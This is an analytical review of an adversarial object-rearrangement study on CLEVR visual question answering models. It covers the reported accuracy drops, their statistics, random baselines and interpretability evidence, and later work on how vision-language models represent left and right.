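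The adversary uses any move that earns the reward, whether or not the move tests reasoning. When Mouselinos and colleagues removed the limits on position, the adversary stretched the scenes, and a tested model then mistook a blue cube for a sphere, and a large brown cylinder and a large yellow cube for small ones. The limits prevent this stretching but don't change the reward, so a move that makes an object harder to recognise still earns as much as one that exposes an error in how the model interprets "left of".

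### Results for the adversary that reads the scene graph

Mouselinos and colleagues trained a separate adversary for each mini-game, a random set of 10, 100 or 1,000 CLEVR items. They ran each mini-game thirty times, with a newly initialised adversary each time. They likened a game with one item to a pixel attack designed for a single image, and a game with the whole dataset to a "universal" pixel attack, which uses the same change on every image. They did not attempt the whole dataset because of the computing time.

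The table gives their average accuracy after rearrangement, in per cent.

| Model | CLEVR accuracy | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 72.1 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 70.2 |
| RN | 93.2 | 80.5 | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| FiLM | 96.2 | 83.9 | 89.1 | 93.8 |
| IEP | 96.9 | 84.3 | 90.3 | 94.1 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 98.0 |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 93.7 | 96.1 | 98.5 |
| State-Input Transformer | 96.8 | 89.3 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

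On 10 items, FiLM's average accuracy is 12.3 percentage points below its CLEVR accuracy, MDETR's is 6.0 points below and TbD's is 5.1 points below.

A model's accuracy on CLEVR is only loosely related to how much it loses. RN, FiLM and IEP score between 93.2% and 96.9%, and each loses about 13% of its correct answers in the smallest games. SAN scores more than 20 points lower but loses only slightly more, 14.2%. TbD and MDETR, which both score above 99%, lose the least among the models that work from pictures. They also give the same answer before and after the move more often, 94.7% of the time for TbD and 93.4% for MDETR in the smallest games, compared with 85.2% for FiLM and 76.1% for SAN.

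For every model, the average loss shrinks as the mini-game grows. Since the model and the kind of question stay the same, this reflects the difficulty of the search. An adversary can learn something close to a separate trick for each of ten items, but with 1,000 items a single network has to find moves that work across many different scenes.

The larger games therefore miss many failures. One adversary trained on 1,000 items changes about 12 of MDETR's correct answers. Dividing the same items into a hundred games of ten would reveal about 60 failures if each game matched the average small game. The small games give a better estimate of how many items have at least one arrangement that fools the model. Their results set an upper limit of roughly 94% on the worst-case robustness of TbD and MDETR, subject to sampling error.

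Mouselinos and colleagues also report the worst game for each model and size. Each cell below shows the percentage accuracy before and after the move.

| Model | Worst game of 10 | Worst game of 100 | Worst game of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 80.0 → 28.0 | 74.0 → 47.6 | 72.3 → 68.4 |
| RN | 100.0 → 47.0 | 94.0 → 63.2 | 93.1 → 90.0 |
| FiLM | 100.0 → 48.0 | 98.0 → 75.6 | 96.4 → 90.8 |
| IEP | 100.0 → 48.0 | 98.0 → 74.4 | 97.1 → 93.9 |
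| TbD | 100.0 → 69.0 | 100.0 → 91.1 | 99.4 → 95.5 |
| MDETR | 100.0 → 60.0 | 100.0 → 86.4 | 99.5 → 94.5 |
| State-Input Transformer | 100.0 → 77.0 | 97.0 → 92.6 | 97.2 → 95.1 |

In its worst ten-question game, MDETR answered every question correctly before the move and about six afterwards. In its worst game of 1,000, its accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points.

### An adversary that sees only the picture

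In a second version of the experiment, the adversary still moved objects in the scene graph but chose its moves based on the rendered picture. The average accuracies show that this made the adversary much weaker.

| Model | CLEVR accuracy | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 72.1 | 63.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 |
| RN | 93.2 | 86.4 | 90.8 | 91.6 |
| FiLM | 96.2 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
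| IEP | 96.9 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 96.6 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.6 | 99.4 |
| State-Input Transformer | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 96.5 |

In games of ten, FiLM loses an average of 2.6% of its correct answers, down from 12.7%, and IEP loses 2.5%, down from 13.0%. TbD and MDETR lose none. RN loses 7.2%, roughly half as much as before.

Mouselinos and colleagues offer two explanations, but their results don't distinguish between them. One is that a scene graph is clearer and less ambiguous than a picture, so an adversary can learn from it more easily. The other is that networks trained on pictures may all ignore the same features, so an adversary trained on pictures would overlook the same details as the tested model.

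The tested models were the same in both versions, so the difference in results comes entirely from the search. A laboratory that used only the weaker adversary and games of ten items would have found no failures in TbD or MDETR and might have called them robust. That would have been a mistake, because in games of 100 items even the weaker adversary changed 1.1% of MDETR's correct answers.

### Which questions fail

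Mouselinos and colleagues found that, of the question types, counting and existence questions were the most vulnerable. They attribute this to length, because such questions often need several steps of reasoning and a mistake in any step can make the answer wrong.

The number of objects a question depends on may matter just as much. To count the metal things in a scene of ten objects, a model has to judge all ten correctly, so small recognition errors add up, whereas to name the colour of one object it only has to find that object and recognise its colour. Answering "no" to an existence question also depends on every object, since a single false match changes the answer to "yes". People also had trouble with counting on CLEVR, but they did well on existence questions, so general difficulty is a less convincing explanation for existence questions.

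Some of the published examples involve no spatial relation. Mouselinos shows three failures each for FiLM and TbD. FiLM changed its answer from purple to brown when asked for the colour of the block left of a big blue ball. It also changed its count of objects with the same shape as a big gray object from 1 to 0. TbD found two tiny matte cylinders before the move and one afterwards, and changed its answer from "yes" to "no" when asked whether anything else had the same material as a big yellow ball.

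Of the six questions, only the one about the block contains "left", "right", "in front" or "behind". The other five ask about shape, size, colour or material, so the half-picture rule can't explain those errors. More likely, the model failed to recognise an object in its new place or compared two objects incorrectly. Six examples chosen for display can't show how common each kind of failure is, but they show that the game can expose errors unrelated to the meaning of the spatial words.

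### Reading the averages

The adversary is trained and scored on the same items, so it could memorise them. This is less serious here than in most machine learning, because the program confirms the correct answer for every rearranged scene, and each failure is therefore real however the adversary found it. But the scores don't establish whether the adversary has discovered a general weakness. The researchers could have tested this by training it on one set of items and scoring it on another. If its moves still fooled FiLM on new scenes, they would point to a consistent fault that someone could describe. Otherwise, the adversary would have found only unrelated failures.

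Each reported average accuracy equals the model's accuracy on the whole dataset multiplied by the share of correct answers it kept after the move, so it is not a direct count of right answers. For example, FiLM's accuracy on the whole dataset is 96.2% and its average loss in games of ten is 12.7%, which gives 96.2 × (1 − 0.127) = 83.98, the figure in the paper's appendix. A random set of ten questions may well be easier or harder than CLEVR as a whole, so a direct comparison would have used the same items before and after the move.

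The paper defines the loss as the fraction of times that the adversary changed a correct answer. If this is a fraction of all items, the loss should be subtracted from the starting accuracy. That gives 57.9% for SAN in games of ten, about four points below the published 61.8%. The correction is small for accurate models, moving FiLM by only half a point and leaving MDETR at 93.7%.

The averages also leave out wrong answers that become right. In SAN's games of ten, 23.9% of answers changed, but the loss of correct answers was 14.2%. If both are shares of all items, the remaining 9.7% were answers that were already wrong. Some of them may have become correct, so SAN's net loss could be between 4.5 and 14.2 percentage points. MDETR changed 6.6% of its answers and lost 6.0%, which leaves gains of at most 0.6 points. The omission therefore most affects the result for SAN, the weakest model, and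 barely changes the conclusion about MDETR, the strongest.

### Reading the worst games

In a game of ten items scored once, accuracy can only be a multiple of 10%, yet the published values for the worst games include 48.0%, 69.0% and 77.0%. Mouselinos and colleagues appear to have multiplied each model's accuracy on the whole dataset by the share of answers it kept in the game. In their appendix, which gives more digits, FiLM's value is 48.10, half its CLEVR accuracy of 96.2. TbD's is 69.37, or 99.1 × 0.7, and MDETR's is 59.82, or 99.7 × 0.6. If the values were calculated this way, FiLM lost five answers out of ten, MDETR four and TbD three, and their accuracies after the move were 50%, 60% and 70%.

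The same calculation explains an oddity in the results for the picture-based adversary. MDETR's worst game of ten is listed there as a fall from 100.0% to 99.0%, which would be a loss of one tenth of an answer. The appendix gives 99.70, which is MDETR's accuracy on the dataset, and the average loss for those games is zero, so MDETR lost nothing.

The worst of many games will also be worse than the average by chance alone. Suppose FiLM had the same 12.7% chance of losing each answer in every game, independently. It would lose an average of 1.27 answers per game of ten. But in thirty such games, there is about a 59% chance that at least one would lose four or more answers, and about a 13% chance that at least one would lose five or more. FiLM's actual worst game lost five. Chance and selection would therefore produce most of the gap between its average and worst results, even without an especially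 damaging set of questions.

MDETR's worst game is a little harder to explain by chance. If each answer had a 6.0% chance of being lost, the probability that at least one of thirty games would have three or more losses is about 43%, but for four or more it is only about 6%. MDETR lost four, which may mean that some adversaries learned much better than others, or that some sets of questions were easier to attack. The larger games depend less on luck, and in their worst ones TbD and MDETR lose about 4 and 5 percentage points respectively.

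Quoting the worst games as general results hides these distinctions. Mouselinos writes that FiLM's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 48.0% and MDETR's from 99.7% to 60.0%, but this compares accuracy on the whole dataset with accuracy in the worst game of ten. Even in games of ten, the two best models average slightly above the human score of 92.6%, with TbD at 94.0% and MDETR at 93.7%. These averages don't support the dissertation's conclusion that all the models fell well below the human score and that this invalidates claims of superhuman performance. The human score also comes from ordinary CLEVR pictures, so it is not a fair standard for scenes that an adversary has selected to cause mistakes.

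In the abstract of the original paper, Mouselinos and colleagues make a milder claim, that an adversary can "easily" fool models that otherwise perform at a human level. "Easily" is defensible for FiLM, RN and IEP, which lose about one correct answer in eight. It fits TbD and MDETR less well, because an adversary trained on ten questions usually changes at most one of their answers.

### What the significance test establishes

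Mouselinos and colleagues used a t-test to check whether each average loss differed from zero, the result if the adversary never succeeds, by more than chance would explain. With the scene-graph adversary, the loss differed significantly from zero at the 5% level for every model and every size of game.

A loss cannot be negative, because changing a correct answer can only lower the score. If the adversary succeeds even once in thirty runs, the average loss is above zero. Rejecting the hypothesis that the average loss is zero therefore confirms that failures exist, which one verified example would also show. It doesn't show whether failures are frequent or whether faulty reasoning causes them. With enough items, the test would reject this hypothesis even for a system that runs the right program but sometimes misreads an object.

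For the picture-based adversary, the p-value, which measures how surprising a result would be if the true loss were zero, is a poor guide to the size of the loss. In games of 1,000, TbD loses 0.1% of its correct answers, with a p-value of 0.000 to three decimals. In games of ten, FiLM loses 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.154. The larger loss is statistically uncertain because the small games contain far fewer questions and their results vary more.

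The paper says that only TbD and MDETR convincingly withstood the picture-based adversary. In games of ten, the accuracy results for FiLM, IEP (p = 0.171) and RN (p = 0.065) are also inconclusive at the 5% level, and only SAN and the State-Input Transformer show a clear loss. In games of 100, TbD's loss is also inconclusive (p = 0.078).

The thirty runs may also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. They differ in the adversary's random starting values, but if several used the same ten questions, they measure how reliably training succeeds on those questions, not how much the loss would vary across CLEVR.

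A more informative test would compare the losses caused by the adversary with those caused by valid moves chosen without search, using the same items and number of attempts. The researchers partly did this by comparing the adversary with random placement, which changed far fewer of the model's answers.

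## Random rearrangement and how rare the failures are

Random placement shows how often a model fails when nobody is trying to mislead it. Mouselinos and colleagues wrote a random scene generator that could put any object anywhere, as long as the scene passed CLEVR's validity checks and the program still returned the original answer. It couldn't change the lights or the camera, or add or remove objects. The generator made up to 5,000 tries on each item before moving on.

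Rendering thousands of scenes per item is slow, so the researchers ran the generator only on ten-item mini-games in which the adversary had already lowered the model's accuracy. This should have helped the generator, because at least one item in each such game has an arrangement that the model gets wrong. The table gives each model's accuracy after random moves and compares the losses caused by random moves and by the adversary, both relative to the starting accuracy.

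| Model | Accuracy after random moves (%) | Loss from random moves (%) | Loss from the adversary's moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 71.59 | 0.7 | 14.2 |
| RN | 92.73 | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| FiLM | 95.81 | 0.4 | 12.7 |
| IEP | 96.70 | 0.2 | 13.0 |
| TbD | 99.10 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| MDETR | 99.70 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| State-Input Transformer | 96.50 | 0.3 | 7.7 |

The true gap may be even larger, because the adversary's column repeats its average over all games of ten, while the generator worked only on games in which the adversary had succeeded.

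Good image classifiers similarly withstand random noise fairly well but fail under changes chosen to fool them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) start from this observation in *Robustness of classifiers* and prove that a classifier is robust to random noise if the boundaries between its classes don't curve too sharply. Their proofs concern noise added to an image, so they don't directly apply to rearranged objects.

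Mouselinos omits the random comparison from the dissertation chapter that summarises the CLEVR study, and in the abstract he describes "dramatic performance collapses in real-world scenarios". The random results show no sign of a collapse when the objects' new positions are random rather than chosen by an adversary.

### A formula for rarity

Mouselinos and colleagues also propose a formula for how rare the failures are for one picture and question:

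Rarity = F / 49^N

F is the number of rearranged scenes that the model answers incorrectly, and 49^N is the number of ways to place N objects on the 7 × 7 grid. Three objects have 49³ = 117,649 arrangements, so if the model fails on one, it fails on 0.00085% of them and is right on 99.99915%. The paper gives 99.9915%, which would mean ten failures, and the dissertation repeats the error.

The formula uses a quantity close to average-case robustness, which *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defines as the probability that a prediction stays the same in a region around one input. But the formula underestimates how often failures occur.

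One problem is that 49^N includes arrangements that no valid scene could have. Two objects share a cell in about 6% of the three-object arrangements and 63% of the ten-object ones, and the margin rule excludes many more. Three objects placed at random in the 6 × 6 area would keep the margin in both directions about 42% of the time. If the correct answer also stays the same in half of those scenes, about 25,000 valid arrangements remain. One failure among them is 0.004%, nearly five times the formula's figure. For ten objects, only about one random placement in 90 million keeps the margins, so the formula's figure could be too low by a factor of many millions.

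F is also too small because it counts only the failures found so far. The adversary gets the same reward for repeating a successful move as for discovering a new one, so its training doesn't encourage it to search for the rest. If a scene had 50 failing arrangements and the adversary kept returning to one of them, the formula would give a fiftieth of the correct value.

The result depends so heavily on N that it can't be used to compare scenes. A ten-object scene with a million known failures would score about one in 80 billion, while a three-object scene with a single failure would score one in 117,649. Mouselinos and colleagues acknowledge that many arrangements are invalid and that objects can stand between the grid points, and they introduce the random generator to avoid both problems.

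### What 5,000 tries can detect

If each try is an independent draw and the model answers wrongly on a share p of an item's valid arrangements, the chance of no wrong answers in 5,000 tries is (1 − p)^5000. This equals 5% when p is about 0.06%, so an item with no wrong answers in 5,000 tries has a failure rate below about 0.06%, with 95% confidence. If none of the ten items in a game produces a wrong answer, their average failure rate is below about 0.006%.

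The generator would usually miss rarer failures. It would find none about 61% of the time if the failure rate were 0.01%, and about 95% of the time if the rate were 0.001%. The 0.0% result for TbD and MDETR is therefore compatible with the failures that the adversary found in the same models.

Random placement almost never produces some kinds of valid scene. When Mouselinos and colleagues tested the State-Input Transformer, the adversary tended to crowd the objects together. If a program places five objects at random with the required margins, the chance that all five land within one 2 × 2 square is about one in ten million. If a model failed on every such scene, 5,000 random tries would almost certainly not reveal it.

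Better sampling methods exist for failures this rare. *PRoA* (Zhang et al., 2022) mentions one called multi-level splitting, which earlier researchers applied to pixel changes. For CLEVR, the sampler could keep the arrangements in which the model is least confident of the right answer, try variations on those, and repeat. If each round keeps the lowest 10%, five rounds reach events with a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and 1,000 tries per round could be enough for a rough estimate. However, the method needs the model's confidence, and the CLEVR adversary used only the model's answers.

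### Gaps in the published comparison

The limit of 0.06% assumes that a printed 0.0% means no item failed in 5,000 tries. The figure could instead be the share of all tries that changed a correct answer. The procedure suggests a count of items, since the generator moves on to the next item if it hasn't succeeded by the end of its budget. But the published drops don't fit the procedure as described. One game of ten gives drops in multiples of 10%, and thirty runs of one game would give multiples of 0.33%. Drops of 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.5% must come from a larger set that the paper doesn't describe. The accuracies don't help, because they are again the CLEVR accuracy multiplied by the share of answers kept. FiLM's 95.81, for example, is 96.2 × 0.996.

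The two readings have very different consequences. If FiLM's 0.4% is a share of tries, then about 20 of 5,000 random arrangements fooled it on an average item. Failures would be easy to find without any training, and the adversary's advantage would mainly be that it could return to the ones it had found.

If the 0.4% is a share of items, FiLM's mistakes hardly depend on position. If each item failed on just 0.1% of rearrangements, more than 99% of items would fail at least once in 5,000 tries. FiLM gets 3.8% of ordinary CLEVR items wrong, so nearly all those errors would have to come from particular objects and questions, wherever the objects stand. That is hard to believe, especially of SAN, which gets 28% of items wrong. Some of SAN's correct answers are probably guesses from the question's wording, and those guesses wouldn't change when objects move. But guessing can't account for all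 of SAN's 72.1%, because a network that sees only the question scores 46.8%.

Mouselinos and colleagues also don't report how many scenes the adversary tried during training. That number matters because the part that chooses the moves starts with random settings, so its early moves are close to random and it can't learn from a failure until it finds one. At a failure rate of 0.06%, the first failure on an item would take about 1,700 valid scenes on average, and at 0.001% it would take 100,000. Either the adversary had far more than 5,000 tries per item, or its moves led to different kinds of scene from the random generator's. Giving both methods the same number of rendered scenes and plotting failures against tries would show how much of the gap comes from learning.

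### What the low failure rate rules out

In these games, no model lost more than about 0.7% of its correct answers to a single random rearrangement, however the drop is counted. A drop this small would be unlikely if the models relied heavily on the half-picture rule.

In the four-object scene, the answer to "How many things are left of the red cube?" is 2. A model that counts everything in the left half of the picture is right only if exactly two of the four objects are there. If each object is equally likely to be in either half, this happens in 6 of 16 cases, or about 38%. The model would fail on most random rearrangements, so a few tries would expose it. Random sampling is good at catching crude shortcuts like this, even if nobody has thought of them beforehand.

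The random result for SAN conflicts with the earlier conclusion by Johnson and colleagues that the networks of 2016, including a version of SAN, relied on absolute image position. The random games may have contained few questions that the half-picture rule can answer, but Mouselinos and colleagues don't break the results down by question. The generator may also have moved objects less widely than its description suggests. The random results for TbD and MDETR agree with their high accuracy on the standard test.

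The models have almost certainly learned more than the arrangements in their training pictures. CLEVR's ordinary test set already supports this, because its arrangements are also new. The random generator adds repeated tests of the same objects and question in different arrangements.

The adversary's success suggests that the remaining failures follow some pattern. In games of 1,000 items, a single network chose the moves for every scene and still changed between 1.1% and 2.8% of correct answers. For each of the seven models, this was a larger share than the random generator changed in games of ten items. The result is easier to explain if failing scenes share features, such as crowding, than if each failure is an isolated accident. The evidence is indirect, however, because the adversary may have memorised its successful moves.

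### Which measure to use

For ordinary use, the average failure rate matters most, provided that objects appear in positions like those the generator draws. Zhang et al. argue that checks based only on the worst case can be too pessimistic for realistic applications. Even a rate of 0.06%, though, would mean 600 wrong answers in a million questions.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard between the two, under which a model must withstand most changes instead of all of them. On CLEVR, this could mean answering correctly on at least 99.9% of an item's valid arrangements. Five thousand independent tries without a failure would confirm that level with 95% confidence. Confirming 99.999% would take about 300,000 tries.

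The worst case matters more than the average when someone can choose where the objects go and wants the model to fail. That person needs only one arrangement that causes a failure, and the average only indicates how long it would take to find one by guessing at random. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021), which includes recommendations for the US Department of Defense, encourages worst-case tests even where deliberate manipulation is unlikely, because they may reveal weaknesses that random changes miss. It advises evaluators to report both kinds of result.

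MDETR's losses of 0.0% and 6.0% are not enough to support claims about reasoning, because either misread objects or a faulty rule could produce them. Researchers also have to check whether the model recognised the objects correctly in the scenes where its answer changed.

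## Evidence from inside the models and from human viewers

Mouselinos and colleagues wanted to find out whether errors after objects are moved come from vision or from reasoning, so they inspected four of the models they had tested and showed rearranged scenes to another network and to people. Their results for the State-Input Transformer are also relevant because it receives no picture.

### Attention maps and detected objects

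For SAN, FiLM, TbD and MDETR, the researchers compared each model's internal states on the original and rearranged versions of scenes that had fooled it. Each model's design determined what they could display.

SAN weights the regions of the picture twice, producing two attention maps. On the original scenes, the maps showed the steps from one object to the next that the question required. On the rearranged scenes, the last map concentrated on a single object and gave little weight to others that the answer depended on. SAN's final classifier uses that map, so it lacked much of the information it needed.

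FiLM has no such maps, so Mouselinos and colleagues used gradients to estimate which parts of the picture most affected the answer. In one rearranged scene, these were several objects unrelated to the question. In another, where the model had to pick out spheres, they included a purple cube. The researchers say it is hard to tell whether vision or reasoning failed. FiLM may have mistaken the cube for a sphere, or recognised a cube and failed to exclude it.

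TbD ran the same program on both pictures, as it always does for the same question, and its attention masks matched until the last step. In one example, the last mask spread to an irrelevant gray cube. In the other, the question was whether anything else had the same material as a big yellow ball. The last mask covered many matte objects but peaked near the ball itself, which doesn't count as "anything else".

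TbD's errors look like failures of reasoning because the earlier steps had found the right objects, but an error at the last step can still be an error of vision. The modules that locate objects also use the picture's features, and the last module has to recognise each object's material to find everything made of the same material. The yellow ball is clearer evidence of a reasoning failure, because misjudging a material wouldn't explain why TbD counted the ball as something other than itself.

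The researchers displayed the objects that MDETR detected while answering the question. In the rearranged scenes, it identified all of them correctly but still gave the wrong answer, so they infer that its reasoning failed. This is the best evidence of a reasoning failure among the models that work from pictures, but it doesn't prove one, because MDETR answers questions through separate queries that may not have received the same information as the queries that detect objects.

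The paper shows two failures each for FiLM and TbD. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random from all failures, finding the same fault in both of a model's cases would be compatible with that fault occurring in as few as 22% of the model's failures, since 0.22² is about 5%. The paper also does not compare these failures with rearranged scenes on which the model kept its correct answer. Attention maps change whenever objects move, so a scattered map is informative only if it is more common when the model fails.

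A faulty mask also does not prove that the mask caused the error. TbD's design would let a researcher test this directly by replacing the faulty mask with a correct one and running the rest of the program. If the answer became correct, that would show that the faulty mask had caused the error.

### A transformer that receives exact coordinates

The State-Input Transformer gives the strongest evidence that poor vision can't be the only cause of the drop in accuracy. It receives up to 60 tokens listing each object's size, shape, material, colour and position, and up to 50 tokens for the question. Three learned vectors attend to all of these tokens over five rounds, and a classifier turns the result into an answer. Although the model receives no image, its average accuracy fell from 96.8% to 89.3% in games of ten items.

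The transformer's starting accuracy is also evidence. A system that ran each question's program on this information would score 100%, but the transformer gets 3.2% of ordinary questions wrong. Misperception can't explain any of those errors.

FiLM and IEP have about the same accuracy on CLEVR, so comparing their losses with the transformer's gives a rough estimate of how much vision contributes. FiLM and IEP lost about 13% of their correct answers in games of ten and about 7% in games of 100, while the transformer lost 7.7% and 2.1%. If the models differed only in their input, vision would account for roughly 40% of the loss in the smaller games and 70% in the larger ones. These shares are only approximate because the models also differ in architecture.

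TbD and MDETR work from pictures, but in games of ten they lost a smaller share of their correct answers than the transformer, which receives exact input. Exact input therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and TbD and MDETR may fail for different reasons than the transformer does.

The adversary tends to crowd objects together, which suggests an alternative explanation for the transformer's losses. When two objects have nearly the same left-right position, a network that has learned only an approximate comparison may put them in the wrong order, even when it has their exact coordinates. CLEVR's margin rule allows gaps as small as 0.4 units. The network also has to combine x and y to work out which object is further left, because the axes are at an angle to the camera.

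Small errors could have a large effect in crowded scenes. Suppose the network estimates the left–right gap between two objects with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.2 units. It almost never reverses two objects that are 1 unit apart, but at the minimum spacing of 0.4 units it reverses them about 2.3% of the time. Five objects in a row at that spacing form four neighbouring pairs, so the chance of at least one reversal is about 9% if the errors are independent. Not every question depends on every pair, but an adversary can choose the pairs that matter. A model with a sound procedure and slightly imprecise arithmetic could therefore lose several per cent of its correct answers.

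Whether such an error counts as a failure of reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined. Deciding that one object is left of another is a step in the program, so a wrong decision is an error in executing that step. But a network that compares positions imprecisely has still learned to compare them, whereas one that follows the half-picture rule ignores the second object. Crowded scenes are also extremely rare when objects are placed at random, so the network had little chance to learn from them.

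Questions without spatial relations would help to settle the matter. To answer "How many red things are there?", the transformer needs only the list of colours. If its answer changed after a move, the cause would be the irrelevant coordinates rather than near-ties. The published breakdown uses categories such as counting and existence, which mix questions that involve positions with questions that don't.

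### Whether the rearranged scenes stay readable

The adversary might also succeed by making pictures that are hard for anyone to read. To check this, Mouselinos and colleagues used Slot Attention, a network that learns without labels to divide a picture into separate objects. They took a version trained on CLEVR, added a classifier that names each object's attributes, and ran it on scenes before and after the adversary's moves. It detected the same number of objects, with the same attributes, in both scenes of every pair.

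They don't report how many pairs they checked. Zero changes in 20 pairs would allow a true rate of up to about 14%, while zero in 1,000 would put it below 0.3%. Both published examples contain four objects, and objects hide one another more often in fuller scenes. They also compared only counts and attributes, so the check doesn't show whether the network located the objects precisely enough to determine which was further left. Most importantly, it shows only that one network could read the scenes, and FiLM or SAN may still have misread them.

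The test with people used 20 items, each with one question and two pictures showing the scene before and after the adversary's move. The participants first learned CLEVR's colours, shapes, materials and sizes. They then worked unsupervised, answering the question for both pictures and reporting whether the answer had changed. Their judgements were correct in 91% of cases where the answer stayed the same and 95% of cases where it changed.

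Mouselinos and colleagues describe the items in two different ways. In the text, half of the scenes had fooled models and half had not. In a figure caption, the first half had fooled models without changing the correct answer, while in the second half the correct answer did change. Only the caption's description fits the 95% figure, which refers to changes that people correctly noticed. They also call both figures "precision" in the text, meaning the share of a viewer's verdicts that were right, whereas the caption gives the share of cases that viewers identified. This hardly matters with two equal halves, because identification rates of 91% and 95% imply precisions of about 95% and 91%.

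The number of participants isn't given. If everyone judged all 20 items and the items were split evenly into two sets, at least eight people must have taken part, because no smaller group could produce scores that round to 91% and 95%.

People therefore reported a change in 9% of the pairs where there was none. That error rate is not obviously lower than the models', since in games of ten the adversary changed 5.3% of TbD's answers and 6.6% of MDETR's. But every pair in that half of the survey had already fooled a model, so the model concerned had a 100% error rate on those pairs. This selection biases the comparison against the models, just as searching for scenes that confuse people and then showing them to MDETR would bias it against people. The participants also saw both pictures together and could look for what had moved, while the models answered about each picture separately.

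The experiment suggests only that most of the rearranged scenes remain clear to human viewers. The models' errors on these scenes are therefore unlikely to come from unreadable pictures, although a picture that is clear to a person can still be difficult for a particular network.

### Mirroring the position code in vision-language models

Researchers have since looked more closely at how vision-language models, which answer questions about any kind of image, represent position. In these models, a vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and attaches a position code to each, recording its row and column. It passes the processed patches as a sequence of tokens to a language model, which assigns them its own position numbers and produces the answer. Information about left and right could come from the content of the patches, the encoder's position codes, or the numbers and order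 of the tokens in the language model. Flipping an image changes all three together.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed them separately in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* Their main edit leaves every pixel in place and mirrors only the column part of the encoder's position code, replacing column w with W − 1 − w in an image W patches wide. If a cup is in column 0 and a plate is in column 9 of a ten-column image, the encoder then processes the cup as if it were in column 9 and the plate as if it were in column 0. The researchers compared the model's answer after this edit with its answer when the image itself is flipped.

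They used 383 left–right questions from CV-Bench, a benchmark of two-option questions about images. The table gives their results, in per cent, for one model from each of three openly available series. The last five rows count only questions that the model answered correctly on both the original and the flipped image.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as for the flipped image, no edit | 8.6 | 6.3 | 19.8 |
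| Same answer as for the flipped image, encoder's columns mirrored | 93.2 | 89.6 | 84.3 |
| Left–right answers changed, encoder's columns mirrored | 95.4 | 93.9 | 88.5 |
| Above–below answers changed, encoder's columns mirrored | 5.1 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Left–right answers changed, language model's numbers mirrored | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Left–right answers changed, random column order that keeps the objects' order | 31.2 | 16.6 | 43.5 |
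| Left–right answers changed, random column order that reverses it | 62 | 45 | 70 |

Mirroring the encoder's code is enough to produce most of the answers the models give for a flipped image. It hardly affects answers about above and below, so it doesn't just make the models answer at random. Consistent with this, when Cui and colleagues flipped the pixels but restored the original column codes, 76% to 91% of the left–right answers moved away from those for the flipped image.

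Cui and colleagues point out that much of this follows from the encoder's design. Apart from the position code, the encoder processes a patch in nearly the same way wherever the patch lies, so mirroring the codes has nearly the same effect as moving the patches. The experiment measures how much the final answer depends on the position code.

Mirroring the language model's own position numbers changed few answers. This is weak evidence in the case of Qwen2.5-VL, because its column numbers have so little influence by design that reversing them barely alters the calculation. The same edit changes InternVL3's calculation substantially, but its answers still stayed nearly the same. Reversing the order of the tokens also had little effect in all three series.

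The main caveat is that there are only two possible answers, so any disturbance that makes a model abandon its answer pushes it to the opposite one. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the model has understood a mirrored scene. The random column orders in the table measure this effect. They change more answers when they reverse the order of the two objects, as expected from a model that compares positions. But they also change many answers when they keep that order, and those changes must come from something else, such as the disruption itself.

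*What'sUp*, a set of photographs with the options left, right, on and under, gives a stricter test. When the encoder's columns were mirrored, three models switched sides on 72% to 95% of the left–right answers they had given correctly for both the original and the flipped image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest rate, and its remaining 28% changed to "on" or "under", which mirroring an image would not justify. The edit also made Qwen2.5-VL lose 16 to 18 percentage points on counting questions, where a real flip makes no difference, and left it unable to read single printed words.

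In another control, Cui and colleagues shifted the column codes by half the width of the image, with columns that ran off one edge returning at the other. If both objects are in the left half, this puts both in the right half and keeps their order. A model that compares the objects should then keep its answer, while one that follows the half-picture rule, checking only which half the first object is in, should change it. InternVL3-2B changed its answer on 96.8% of the questions where the shift kept the objects' order, and on 82.6% of those where the shift reversed it. The half-picture rule would produce changes in both cases. In the Qwen models, the shift changed more answers when it reversed the order, which better fits a comparison of the two objects.

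This is suggestive at most. The shift also splits the scene at a seam, which may itself disturb the model, and Cui and colleagues say they did not separate object order from which half of the image the first object lands in. They divided the questions by object order after seeing the main results, and included only those for which they could locate both objects.

They also looked at the questions that models got wrong on the original images. Swapping the two objects in "Is the cup left or right of the plate?" flips the correct answer. In 64% to 93% of the errors, depending on the model and the type of question, the model named the same relation after the swap. It may have failed to connect the relation with the right object, failed to locate the objects, or ignored the second object. The first is a reasoning error and the second a vision error, but the swap doesn't distinguish between them.

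The study therefore shows where the models get information about direction, but not where they compare the objects. Its test also differs from the CLEVR game because mirroring a scene should change the answer to a left–right question, while the moves in the CLEVR game should not change the answer. A model that passes the mirroring test may still change its answer after a move that should not affect it.

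### Stable image features and varying answers

In *From Bias to Balance*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models whether any picture in a 3 × 3 grid matched a caption. One picture always matched, and they moved it through all nine positions. These moves should not change the answer, because the question involves no spatial relation, but the models' accuracy varied with the picture's position.

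To find out whether the vision encoder was responsible, they ran two tests. In the first, they divided each composite image into 400 regions, masked one region at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. The regions that mattered most were in the matching picture, wherever it was placed, so they concluded that the encoder processes it equally well in every position. But they measured the output after the language model had processed the image, so the test shows that the answer depends on the right part of the image and can't isolate the encoder's contribution.

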